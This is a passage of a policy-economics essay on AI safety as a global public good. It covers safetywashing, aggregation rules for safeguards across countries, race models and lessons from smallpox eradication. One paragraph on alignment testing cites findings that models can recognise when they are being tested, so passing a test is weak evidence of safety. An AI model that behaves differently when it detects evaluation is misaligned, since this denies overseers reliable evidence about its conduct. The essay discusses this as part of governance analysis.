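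There is also evidence against the link, concerning what the tests measure. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with their general capabilities. More capable models scored better on many of the safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety. Blomquist and colleagues cite the paper when they warn of "safety-washing", the use of safety language to describe advances in capability.

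A benchmark of this kind has some value, because a model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous medical advice. But a rising score cannot show that safety work caused the improvement, and the same gain in capability may make the model more useful to someone planning an attack. Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work can be separated from capability, including testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They consider research on alignment and model reliability hard to separate.

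Ren and colleagues studied the benchmarks of 2024, and the GPT-6.1 case suggests that some newer tests measure something other than capability. If OpenAI's alignment tests only tracked capability, they should have been easier for a newer and presumably more capable model to pass. This inference is not conclusive, because OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds over the summer, and GPT-6.1 may have had to meet a stricter standard than earlier models did.

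Passing a safety test is weaker evidence than failing one. OpenAI warned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider it alongside findings that models can recognise tests. A good test can therefore give a developer a reason to stop, but it cannot prove that continuing is safe.

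Testing is more useful if the developer decides in advance what it will do when a model fails. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from use inside the company. An institution that pays for tests could ask how many of them are tied to a decision in this way, and how often a result changed the decision. The answers would be more informative than the number of tests, although they would make testing look useless for a careful developer whose models never failed.

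### Does a global good dilute the duty of a few?

A small number of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. If safety is a global public good, everyone has an interest in supplying it, but each party can easily ignore a duty that everyone shares. Blomquist and colleagues take this objection seriously. They think it is reasonable to hold leading developers and states responsible, as people now do, and warn that the global framing could dilute this accountability. It might also discourage private investment, since a company would pay for safety research and then have to share the results.

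The objection does not follow from the definition, which concerns who benefits from a good, not who has a duty to supply it. Clean air is a public good, but a factory owner still has a duty not to pollute it. The Venice scientists called safety a global public good and wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund independent research, but they also wrote that frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross agreed red lines.

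Who should pay for AI safety depends partly on whether it is a benefit that developers provide or a duty not to cause harm. Suppose a new model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and its developer could remove the danger for $200 million. Removing it produces an expected net gain of $800 million for the world, whoever pays. If safety is a benefit that developers provide, it might be fair for everyone who gains to share the cost. But then the developer with the most dangerous model would receive the largest payment, and others would learn that recklessness is profitable. When a risk has an identifiable source, it is better to start from the developer's duty and save public money for work that no single developer owes, such as basic research.

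The objection is stronger as a prediction about politics. A government that does not want to regulate its own companies can say that it is waiting for a global agreement. Gardels argues that money and national security concerns have already shifted the momentum to "the most ambitious and least cautious". Yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 without a treaty, and a national regulator with the right powers could order a similar delay without one. Blomquist and colleagues argue more generally that if one organisation can implement a safety measure effectively by itself, an international agreement about it may waste time and resources.

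The global framing can also put too much of the burden on countries that create little of the risk. Critics of climate governance have objected to treaties that held all countries equally responsible for a problem they had caused unequally. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the goal but owe different amounts of effort. An agreement on AI could follow this principle by placing the heaviest duties on the states where frontier developers operate, since those states can best inspect a model and stop its release.

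## How do national and international inputs combine?

Placing heavy duties on a few states would make the world much safer only if their extra care can make up for carelessness elsewhere. It can if global safety depends on the sum of every country's safeguards, but not if a single badly controlled model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

In economics, a public good's aggregation technology is the rule for how separate contributions combine into the total amount. Economists used to assume that the total was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer worked out two alternatives, the weakest-link and best-shot rules. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian explains all three with city walls. If one wall's strength depends on the builders' total effort, the rule is summation. If attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point, the wall is only as good as the laziest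 builder's work, and the rule is weakest-link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough, and the rule is best-shot.

Two further rules are common. In the table, *g* with a number is one country's contribution and *G* is the total.

| Rule | Total amount of the good | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ | Cuts in carbon emissions |
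| Weighted sum | *G* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ | Cuts in soot, which the wind carries to some countries and not others |
| Weakest-link | *G* = the smallest *g* | A dyke around an island, with each family keeping up one stretch |
| Best-shot | *G* = the largest *g* | Finding the formula for a vaccine |
| Threshold | *G* = 0 until the sum reaches a minimum | A satellite system that needs a certain number of satellites to work at all |

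The $10 billion safety measure that ten countries could buy whole or not at all was a threshold good.

Many real goods fall between these rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, gives a formula for some of them. The formula ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank a weight. The result is summation if every weight is 1, and weakest-link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that fall gradually describe a good for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

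### Three countries

Suppose three countries have safeguard levels of 8, 6 and 2. The sum is 16, the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 8. The countries can add three more units, and a laboratory is working on a testing method that would raise every country's level by a quarter.

| | Levels | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8, 6, 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Three units to the strongest | 11, 6, 2 | 19 | 2 | 11 |
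| Three units to the weakest | 8, 6, 5 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| The shared method, used by all | 10, 7.5, 2.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 10 |
| The shared method, but the weakest lacks the staff to use it | 10, 7.5, 2 | 19.5 | 2 | 10 |

Under summation, the three units add the same amount wherever they go. Under best-shot, they raise the maximum from 8 to 11 if they go to the strongest country, but only to 9 if they go to the middle country, and not at all if they go to the weakest. Under weakest-link, they help only in the weakest country. With Hirshleifer's ranked weights set at 1, a half and a quarter, from weakest to strongest, the total starts at 7. It rises to 7.75 if the strongest country gets the units and to 10 if the weakest does.

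The last row of the table matters most for shared inputs. In it, everyone can download the method, but one country has nobody who can run it. Under summation, this lowers the world total by only half a unit out of 20. Under weakest-link, the method achieves nothing. The same can happen under a threshold rule. If the three countries need a total of 20, the missing staff in one country leave all three with nothing.

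### The game behind each rule

The rules also change each government's incentives. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to supply one unit of safeguards, which costs $4 billion. Under summation, each unit is worth $3 billion to each country. Under weakest-link, each country gets $6 billion if both supply a unit and nothing otherwise. Under best-shot, each gets $6 billion if at least one supplies a unit. One country's net gain, in billions of dollars, is as follows:

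| | Both supply | It alone supplies | The other alone supplies | Neither supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The summation row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and each misses a gain of 2. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with labour markets, gives the general condition for two identical actors. Each actor's payoff must be highest when it holds back while the other contributes, second highest when both contribute, third when neither does, and lowest when it contributes alone. The summation row meets this condition, since 3 > 2 > 0 > −1.

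The weakest-link row is an assurance game. Each country wants to supply its unit if it expects the other to do the same, but not otherwise. Neither gains by cheating, but either may hold back out of mistrust. Best-shot leads to a game of chicken, in which each country would act if the other didn't but would much rather the other did.

A threshold good combines an assurance game with an incentive to free-ride. Suppose the good needs contributions from two of three countries. A country that fears neither of the others will contribute is in an assurance game, while one that expects both to contribute has a reason to stay out. In a weighted sum, whether a country contributes without an agreement depends on how much of the benefit it keeps. If a unit costs $4 billion and yields $6 billion in benefits, $5 billion of which stays at home, a country will supply it without an agreement.

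When countries can choose how much to supply, Varian's analysis gives sharper predictions. Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is 1 − *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the combined effort. A unit of effort costs $1 billion everywhere, and avoiding the disaster is worth $20 billion to one country, $8 billion to a second and $2 billion to a third. Under summation, the country with the most at stake contributes until the chance of avoiding the disaster reaches 95 percent. The other two would have stopped at a lower level, so they contribute nothing and the first country pays the full cost. The efficient level for all three is about 97 percent, so the shortfall is small.

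Under weakest-link, the country with $2 billion at stake stops at 50 percent, and the others have no reason to go further, although the efficient level is 90 percent. Fifty percent is the best outcome the three can expect, because any lower level, including zero, is also stable if all three choose it. If each country instead had $10 billion at stake, all three would be willing to go to 90 percent. Varian proves that any number of identical parties would be willing to go to the efficient level. Differences between countries are therefore the problem for a weakest-link good, not the number of countries in itself. But a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs or very little to lose.

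Laboratory experiments support the ranking of the rules. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least under weakest-link and greatest under best-shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But they used a sequential design, in which one party sees what the other has done before choosing. Varian shows that this lets a weakest-link group reach its best stable level, because the first mover knows that the second will match it up to a point. Under summation, moving in sequence can make the outcome worse, because the first mover may contribute nothing and leave the other to provide the good. Governments often can't see how careful a rival's AI laboratories are, so the experiments probably overstate how well weakest-link goods would be provided in AI.

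Varian also compares legal remedies. Where efforts add up, it works to charge everyone's losses to whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. In the weakest-link case, making a party pay for all the harm is not enough in general. A court has to set a level of due care and charge only those who fall below it. Everyone then also knows which of the many stable levels to aim for. An agreed safety standard could give countries the same shared target, although there may be no court to enforce it.

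### A model with two kinds of input

The three-country example had a national input, such as staff, and a shared one, the testing method. A general model needs only two lines:

$$G = A(g_1, \dots, g_n), \qquad g_i = f_i(x_i, z)$$

Here *x* is what country *i* supplies for itself, such as inspectors and legal powers, and *z* is the shared input, which every country can use at once. The function *f* turns the two into that country's safeguards, and *A* is the aggregation rule. In the example, *f* was *x* × (1 + *z*), with *z* = 0.25, except in the country without staff, where *z* made no difference.

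How much of each input should there be? Let *MB* again be what one more unit of the final good is worth to a country. Adding a little to *x* in country *i* raises that country's safeguards, which may raise the total, which benefits every country. The efficient amount is where the value at the end of this chain equals the cost of the last bit of *x*:

$$\Big(\sum_j MB_j\Big)\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial g_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = c_i'(x_i)$$

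For the shared input, the same reasoning gives

$$\Big(\sum_j MB_j\Big)\sum_i \frac{\partial A}{\partial g_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z} = C'(z)$$

where *c*′ and *C*′ are the marginal costs of the two inputs. Both conditions begin with the summed benefits from Samuelson's condition. The second adds up effects over countries as well, because one method works in all of them at once. (Under weakest-link and best-shot the total has kinks, so the conditions hold only away from the points where two countries tie. With a threshold, one has to compare whole packages instead.)

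Economists worked out similar conditions for public inputs to private industry. Under the Kaizuka rule, from a 1965 paper, a government should supply such an input until the extra revenue it brings, summed over all firms, equals its marginal cost. *Optimality rules for the provision of collective factors of production* (Sandmo, 1972) is another early treatment. Here, however, the input produces a public good instead of something firms sell, so the benefits must be summed twice, over the places where the input works and over the people who enjoy the result.

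Colombier (2003), in *The inefficiency of firm-augmenting public input vs. the inapplicability of provision rules*, argues that the Kaizuka rule fails for one class of public input because no efficient amount exists in the long run. All firms can use the input at once, but each firm must divide its use among its own workers. If new firms can enter freely, they keep entering until each is at its cheapest size, and at that point a little more of the input adds nothing to output. The input still costs money, so the rule can't hold. This need not undermine the model, because the argument depends on free entry, and countries don't set themselves up whenever there is a profit in it. But this kind of input, which all users can share but each must ration internally, is a good description of a testing method that only six people in a ministry can run.

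### Why "can supply" does not mean "will supply enough"

A government that considers only its own citizens replaces the summed benefits with its own:

$$MB_i\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial g_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = c_i'(x_i)$$

The rest of the condition is the same. It doesn't require a treaty, a foreign laboratory or a shared facility, so *x* can be a purely domestic input, such as a salary in a national ministry. The country will still buy too little of *x* whenever other countries share the benefit of what *x* produces.

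This example uses the same three countries and assumes summation, with each unit of the total worth $1 billion to each country. With the shared method in use, one more unit of inspectors adds 1.25 units of safeguards, which is worth $3.75 billion to the three countries together but only $1.25 billion to the country that hires the inspectors. If the inspectors cost $2 billion, that country's government will not hire them, even though its parliament has the power and the money to do so and no other country could do the job better. The fact that national bodies can supply inspectors therefore doesn't show that they will supply enough.

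*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the same gap for the decision to deploy a dangerous AI system. Two players race, and a failure would ruin both. Let *I* be the cost of deploying, *D* the loss that ruin brings to each player, and π the chance that all goes well. When the winner takes everything, the leader deploys once the prize is worth more than

$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

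A planner who cared about both players would count the loss from ruin twice, replacing *D* with 2*D*. With *I* at 10, *D* at 100 and π at 0.9, the leader deploys for any prize above about 22, while the planner would wait for a prize above about 33. The leader in this model is well informed and not reckless, but it deploys too early because it counts only the losses it would suffer itself.

The national condition and the efficient one are identical if no benefit crosses the border. They also give the same result under weakest-link aggregation if the countries have equal stakes and costs and each trusts the others to match its contribution. Most of AI safety probably fits neither case.

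A shared input has its own aggregation rule, which may differ from that of the final good. Producing the testing method is a best-shot problem because one laboratory's success is enough, even if the safety it serves is weakest-link. Under summation, the method adds 4 units, worth $4 billion to each country. If it costs $3 billion, any one country would pay for it alone, but each hopes that another will. If it costs $5 billion, none will pay for it alone, although together they would gain $12 billion. The research that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on even rivals to share is a *z* of this kind.

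### The rules applied to AI

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum applied this approach to AI in a 2021 paper. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they argued that the difficulty of collective action may depend partly on whether one actor or some combination of several determines the result. Blomquist and colleagues matched three of the rules to parts of AI safety. They suggest that developing standards for safety assessment requires aggregate effort, as regulating ozone-destroying chemicals did. Under the weakest-link rule, they suggest, every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring. They add that the best-shot rule might apply to breakthroughs such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification.

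The matching is useful, but I would change one part of it. Writing a good assessment standard may need only one competent group, which is closer to best-shot, but many countries need to adopt it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to places with looser rules if too few countries participate. That is a weakest-link concern, although they raise it under aggregate effort.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) connects a similarly mixed set of capacities with catastrophic risk: safety research, adversarial testing, control over deployment, independent verification and cross-border notification of risks. One country's research can serve every country, but control over deployment has to exist wherever a dangerous model is deployed, and notification only works if the recipients read the warnings. No single rule covers all of these capacities, so it makes more sense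 to ask which rule fits the final good.

### Which rule fits catastrophic risk?

If any one of several countries could cause a global catastrophe, the world is safe only if none of them does. If two countries run independent risks of 1 percent and 10 percent, the combined risk is 10.9 percent. Eliminating the safer country's risk would lower the total only to 10 percent, while halving the riskier country's would lower it to about 6 percent.

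Risks from different sources are easier to combine when expressed as hazard, a measure of accumulated danger that adds up across sources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the standard formula *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard and *P* is the probability of catastrophe. It sets *H* so that development without any deliberate slowing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a very pessimistic assumption. In one of its calculations, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If all the danger lay after that year, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 39 percent.

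The three countries can use the same formula. Let each unit of safeguards halve a country's hazard, and let *w* stand for how much frontier development the country hosts:

$$H = w_1 2^{-g_1} + w_2 2^{-g_2} + w_3 2^{-g_3}$$

The variable *w* is 1 for a country that hosts frontier developers and 0 for one that doesn't. The probability of catastrophe is as follows.

| | All three host frontier developers | The weakest hosts none |
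|---|---|---|
| At the start (8, 6, 2) | 23.6% | 1.9% |
| Three units to the strongest | 23.4% | 1.6% |
| Three units to the weakest | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| The shared method, used by all | 16.7% | 0.6% |
| The shared method, but the weakest can't use it | 22.6% | 0.6% |

Hazards add up across countries, so removing a given amount has the same effect anywhere. But in the middle column, the weakest country produces 93 percent of the hazard, so the risk depends almost entirely on that country's safeguards, and the rule for combining safeguards is close to weakest-link. In the right-hand column, the same country has equally poor safeguards, but they don't matter because it has nothing dangerous to guard. The weak link is now the country with a safeguard level of 6, and three more units there would cut the risk to 0.6 percent.

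So a weighted sum of hazards best fits the risk of catastrophe from frontier development, with nearly all the weight on a few states. Among those states, the sum behaves much like a weakest-link rule. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. If so, their call for basic safety capabilities in every jurisdiction is too broad for this danger, at least for now. The weights will change as more countries become able to build dangerous models, and each of those countries will add hazard unless its safeguards are perfect.

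When the risk is misuse, the outcome depends on more countries. An attacker can steal a model in one country and run it in another, or pick the least protected model that is good enough for the job. The relevant minimum is therefore the protection of the least protected capable model, wherever it is, and a country with no developers may still matter because of who operates there. Safeguards don't have to be unbreakable to deter attackers. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the attacker gives up if the defender's cost, as a share of what the defender stands to lose, is lower than the attacker's cost as a share of what the attacker stands to win.

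### When one country's restraint backfires

All of these rules assume that extra care in one country never makes the world less safe, but that assumption can fail in a race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following country that both develop frontier AI, and assigns each possible catastrophe to whichever country causes it first. If the follower is ignored, a ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and a lag on the models the leader uses for research and development lowers it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, the same measures raise the global probability from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the lag.

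The breakdown by country explains the reversal. In the unrestrained race, the leader accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points and the follower for 13. Under the ceiling, the leader's share falls to 50 points and the follower's rises to 47. The ceiling makes the leader safer, but the delay gives the follower more time to cause a disaster. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, and the model's hazards are high throughout, so the direction of the change deserves more attention than its size. In the notation of the model above, ∂*A*/∂*g* is negative for the leader as long as the follower races.

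*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can be enough to make a leader slow down. In its two-country model, both sides pause if each thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. In another case, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. In terms of the efficiency conditions, the frontrunner's own *MB* is large enough to justify restraint. But a pause that makes sense for the frontrunner could still increase the danger to everyone, if *Agreements Have a Clock* is right about how the follower uses the time.

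What governments can do about this depends on which game they are in, which researchers disagree about. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites one analysis in which an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma for only some parameter values and an assurance game for the rest. It also cites Katzke and Futerman, who argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could rely on the other to do the same. If they are right, an agreement mainly has to let each country verify that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would gain by breaking the agreement even if compliance could be verified, so the others also need a way to penalize violations.

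A safeguard that doesn't delay the leader avoids much of the problem. If a shared testing method lets the leader find faults without slowing down, the follower gains no extra time to catch up, and it can use the method too.

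## What decides whether an input must be supplied internationally?

A testing method that one laboratory writes can help every country with the staff to run it, but global benefits alone do not determine whether an international body has to write it. Economists have long studied a similar question within countries, which is what tasks a city, a province or a national government should take on. Their answers help here, but need some changes to apply to inputs and to states, which have no government above them.

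### Matching boundaries to benefits

Mancur Olson proposed the best-known rule in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* explains that, under fiscal equivalence, the area that benefits from a policy should coincide with the territory of the government that runs and pays for it. If a province builds a dam that also protects the province downstream, it will count only its own benefit and build too small a dam. The opposite mismatch causes waste. If taxpayers all over the country pay for a park that only one town uses, the town will ask for a bigger park than it would be willing to pay for alone.

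Wallace Oates explained in 1972 why the largest government should not provide everything. According to his decentralization theorem, if central provision saves no money and one jurisdiction's policy does not affect its neighbours, people are at least as well off when each place gets the amount that is efficient for it as when every place gets "any single, uniform level of consumption" (quoted in Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*).

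For example, suppose two countries inspect the AI software in their hospitals. The best level of inspection is 8 units for one and 4 for the other, and missing it by *x* units costs a country *x*² million dollars. If each country sets its own level, neither loses anything. If a joint body imposes 6 units on both, each is 2 units off and loses $4 million, for a total loss of $8 million.

If the two countries' hospitals use the same software, however, each unit of inspection in one country also saves the other *s* million dollars. Each country should then do *s*/2 units more than it wants for itself, but it won't if it decides alone. The joint body will add the extra units, but it still sets the same level of inspection for both countries, even though they differ.

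$$\text{loss from deciding separately} = 2\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad \text{loss from a uniform rule} = 2\times 2^2 = 8$$

The uniform rule is better only if *s* is above 4, which is also the gap between the two countries' ideal levels. So the case for a uniform rule is stronger when the spillover is large and the countries' ideal levels are close.

The two countries could also keep different levels, without losing anything, by agreeing that each will do *s*/2 more than it wants for itself. A spillover therefore calls for an agreement, but not necessarily for a uniform rule or a joint agency. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argues that central governments seldom tailor services this well because they don't know what people in each place want and they face political pressure to treat every place equally. Governments negotiating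 with one another know more about their own countries, but they have a motive to understate what the good is worth to them.

Separate governments can sometimes deal with spillovers without a uniform rule. In a model by Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues, local governments do so when voters elect them but national party leaders choose the candidates, because those leaders care about votes in the whole country. Data on education and health in 135 countries over 30 years support the model. No party leadership chooses candidates across countries such as the United States and China, so states have to rely on agreements.

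### Subsidiarity and its exceptions

The Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in November 1993, included the principle of subsidiarity. Outside its exclusive powers, the European Community could act only if member states could not sufficiently achieve an objective themselves and the Community could achieve it better.

Sandler instead derives subsidiarity from Olson's rule, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). In this version, the body that decides about a good should cover the good's spillover range. Applied strictly, this assigns global goods to multilateral institutions, regional goods to regional ones and national goods to nations. It also limits negotiations to those with a stake in the outcome, who will meet again and so have a reason to keep their promises. Regions can try different methods and copy what works, and global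 institutions are kept from taking on more tasks than they can do well.

Sandler allows several exceptions. One is economies of scale. UN peacekeeping costs less per deployment than it would if every region kept its own forces and equipment. Another is economies of scope, where one institution uses the same staff or communications network to supply several goods. Those goods will rarely have the same range, so the institution's territory won't match all of them. Sometimes no suitable institution exists. River blindness affected parts of Latin America, Africa and the Arabian peninsula, so the drug company Merck, the World Health Organization (WHO), donors and affected countries formed a partnership in which Merck donated the drug. Some goods also need capacity that the affected region lacks, such as laboratories to search for an HIV vaccine.

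The rule is about who benefits from a good, but all of these exceptions are about how people produce or organise it, and that difference matters a great deal for inputs.

### Why a global outcome can have national inputs

Oates favours assigning a service to the lowest level of government that covers the area of its benefits and costs, though he calls this a guideline and not a firm principle. Taken literally, it would assign nearly all work on catastrophic AI risk to a world body, because everyone benefits from a lower risk. But a Korean inspector who examines a dangerous model in Seoul gets her right to enter the building and demand documents from Korean law, even though her work may protect people everywhere. Moving her to a UN payroll would not give her any more power. The benefit to foreigners is a reason for them to help pay for more inspectors than Korea would hire by itself, but not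 a reason to employ the inspectors.

Disease control is similar. Kaul and Faust (2001) observe in *Global public goods and health* that it often follows a "bottom-up production path", with most of the policy work done inside countries.

Conversely, one country's agency can supply something the whole world uses. Moon, Røttingen and Frenk give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration. When it approves a new medicine, regulators everywhere learn that a competent agency found the medicine safe and effective. As with GPS, the United States didn't need a treaty to produce that information.

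### Five questions

The following questions are a better guide to who has to supply an input than the range of its benefits.

| Question | What a "yes" calls for | Example from health |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input lose its value unless it is common to all? | One agreed version, whoever drafts it | The international classification of diseases |
| Does it need data that no one country holds? | An arrangement for sharing data | Early warning of epidemics |
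| Would one supplier's version serve everyone? | Any capable supplier, national or international | Knowing which dose of a drug cures a disease |
| Does it need legal compulsion or secret access that only a state has? | A national authority | Ordering a quarantine |
| Would pooling save much cost? | A shared facility for enough countries to make it worthwhile | A vaccine stockpile |

Only the questions about commonality and data can show that countries have to act together. If one version would serve everyone, a single country can supply it. If the work needs compulsion, a state has to do it. Pooling can save money, but that doesn't make a joint supplier necessary.

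Many inputs are more convenient when countries share them but still useful when they don't. A hospital inspector's checklist works even if no other country uses it, whereas cholera figures can't be added up if countries define a case differently. Safety rules might also need to be common if companies would otherwise move to wherever the rules are loosest, but the evidence for such races to the bottom is weaker than one might expect. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed some responsibility for the environment to the states. According to Oates, every study of the episode found no drop in spending on pollution control and no decline in environmental quality. American states share a federal government and courts, so this does not prove that countries would behave as well. Still, anyone who says a rule must be common to prevent a race should show that companies would move.

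For data, the question is who holds the raw information, not who is able to analyse it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, coastal countries needed a warning system that none of them could run alone, because the waves had struck both Asia and Africa. Sandler put its cost at $20 million to $60 million and argued that Pacific countries should also take part, because linking the system to their satellites and monitoring devices would cut costs and improve protection.

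An input doesn't need to be produced internationally if one supplier's version would serve every country, although countries may still need to agree on who will pay. But a version made for one country may not suit another. For example, an American regulator deciding whether to approve a drug weighs its risks and benefits for Americans, while in a country where the disease is more common, the same side effects might be worth accepting. Moon, Røttingen and Frenk suggest that experts at the WHO or elsewhere could help other countries adapt such decisions, which would be easier if the American agency published its detailed analysis.

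The need for compulsion can override the answers to the other questions. An international laboratory might be cheaper and have better staff, but it can't force a company to hand over a model unless a state grants it that power. The usual solution is to split the task, so that national officials obtain the evidence under their own law and record it in a format that all countries share.

For pooling, a short calculation is useful. Suppose a testing facility costs *F*, *n* countries share it equally, and each country also bears a cost *k* from negotiating with the others and accepting a facility that does not quite suit it. Then:

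$$\text{saving per country} = F\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) - k$$

If the facility costs $50 million, two countries that share it save $25 million each before subtracting *k*. Five countries save $40 million each, ten save $45 million and a hundred save $49.5 million. Each of five countries therefore gets four-fifths of the greatest possible saving. *k* probably rises with the number of members, so the best group may be quite small, and high cost is a good reason to share a facility with a few partners but seldom a reason to include every country.

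### Supplying, financing, coordinating and using

Providing an input involves making it, paying for it and using the result, which different people can do. Someone may also have to keep several contributors from duplicating or missing work. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for instance, is a public body that assesses whether medical technologies are worth their price, and another country's health service can use its assessments without any coordination. In cases like this, Moon, Røttingen and Frenk think new international money is needed only to help other countries adapt what already exists.

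An institution can have an international staff and mandate while a few governments and foundations set its priorities through funding. The WHO was responsible for global standards and guidelines when Moon and colleagues wrote in 2017, but donors had earmarked about 80 percent of its budget of roughly $2 billion a year. This gave them considerable influence over which standards and guidelines it could afford to work on.

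The budget a government draws on can also matter. Kaul and Faust argue that rich countries should pay for part of global disease control from their health budgets, instead of treating it all as aid, because the spending partly protects their own citizens. Most countries already paid their regular WHO contributions from their health budgets.

### What "international" can mean

Even when countries do need to act together, they have a choice of institutions.

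| Form | What it does well | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Setting rules that bind nearly all states | Moving quickly and enforcing the rules |
| Club of states | Pooling money or secrets among partners who trust one another | Covering countries outside the club |
| Network of national agencies | Exchanging methods and information | Settling disputes between its members |
| Private body | Running a technical service or mobilising money | Compelling anyone, and answering to the public |

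The WHO is a treaty body. NATO is a club of states that took on peacekeeping in Europe after the Cold War, while the UN did most peacekeeping elsewhere. Sandler describes the Consultative Group for International Agricultural Research as a network, and thinks networks are cheap when their members need to share little more than information and good practice. In the same chapter, Sandler classes Intelsat as a private consortium whose members shared the satellites that carried most intercontinental phone calls and paid according to use.

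A country can belong to several of these arrangements at once. *Federalism and clubs* (1992) describes overlapping jurisdictions, each responsible for one class of public goods, with membership that varies by task. For AI, a country might join a treaty on reporting emergencies, a small club for testing models with classified information, and a looser network for research methods.

Such a system can leave gaps between its parts. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods notes that eradicating smallpox may have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war. The WHO ran the campaign but had neither the means nor the authority to intervene in the war.

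### Smallpox

The smallpox campaign shows most clearly who has to do what to produce a global public good. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the WHO's official history of the campaign, describes its poor start. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, unanimously approved a Soviet proposal for global eradication but set aside no special funds. Until 1966 the WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on smallpox, and most countries did little.

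The Assembly then approved $2.4 million for 1967 by a very narrow margin. An intensified programme began that January, when 31 countries or territories still had endemic smallpox and 10 to 15 million people a year were catching it. The last naturally occurring outbreak was in October 1977. WHO smallpox staff eventually numbered more than 100, while tens of thousands of national staff searched for cases and vaccinated people.

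| Who paid, 1967–1979 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Countries with endemic smallpox | about 200 |
| WHO voluntary fund | 37.6 |
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 |
| Governments giving direct aid | 24.3 |
| Other UN bodies | 2.5 |

Most of the supply for smallpox eradication was national, as was about two-thirds of the money. Eradication was a bargain for rich countries. In 1968, protection against smallpox cost the United States about $150 million, including lost working time. Two years of that cost would have paid for the entire thirteen-year campaign. The United States would therefore have gained even if it had paid for everything, yet the programme struggled for funds throughout. *Lessons and Benefits* attributes this partly to politics, because governments get thanks from the patients they treat but have only statistics to show for prevention, and donors plan only three to five years at a time.

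Paying for the whole smallpox campaign would not have been enough, because other governments had to cooperate. The WHO could not compel member states to keep their promises, so its staff relied on persuasion and went directly to heads of state when lower officials didn't respond. According to the history, a few donor governments might have cleared smallpox from many countries without the WHO, but probably not from the whole world.

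The five questions explain most of this division of labour. A vaccine formula could serve every country. Vaccination teams needed the authority and local knowledge of national health services, and reports of cases were useful worldwide only if countries shared them. However, the questions miss one task that had to be international, which was checking that smallpox was gone. Countries could stop vaccinating only if they believed it was gone everywhere else, and some governments had hidden cases. The WHO therefore appointed 22 international commissions of independent scientists, including sceptics, and they visited 63 countries. Indonesia set a useful precedent in 1974 by letting its commission go anywhere, see any record and question anyone.

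A national agency could have investigated just as competently, but foreigners would have had less reason to believe its findings. The list therefore needs a sixth question, which is whether other countries would trust the result if one country supplied it. Trust is probably more important for AI, because the countries with the most skilled testers are also rivals.

### The International Health Regulations

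Unlike smallpox eradication, watching for new epidemics has no end point. *Control of Communicable Diseases as a Global Public Good* (Hein, 2020) traces the international rules for this work to a series of conferences that began in 1851, though governments did not sign a binding convention until 1892. The current rules, the 2005 International Health Regulations, bind 196 states. They require each state to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO and to maintain minimum "core capacities", such as disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff.

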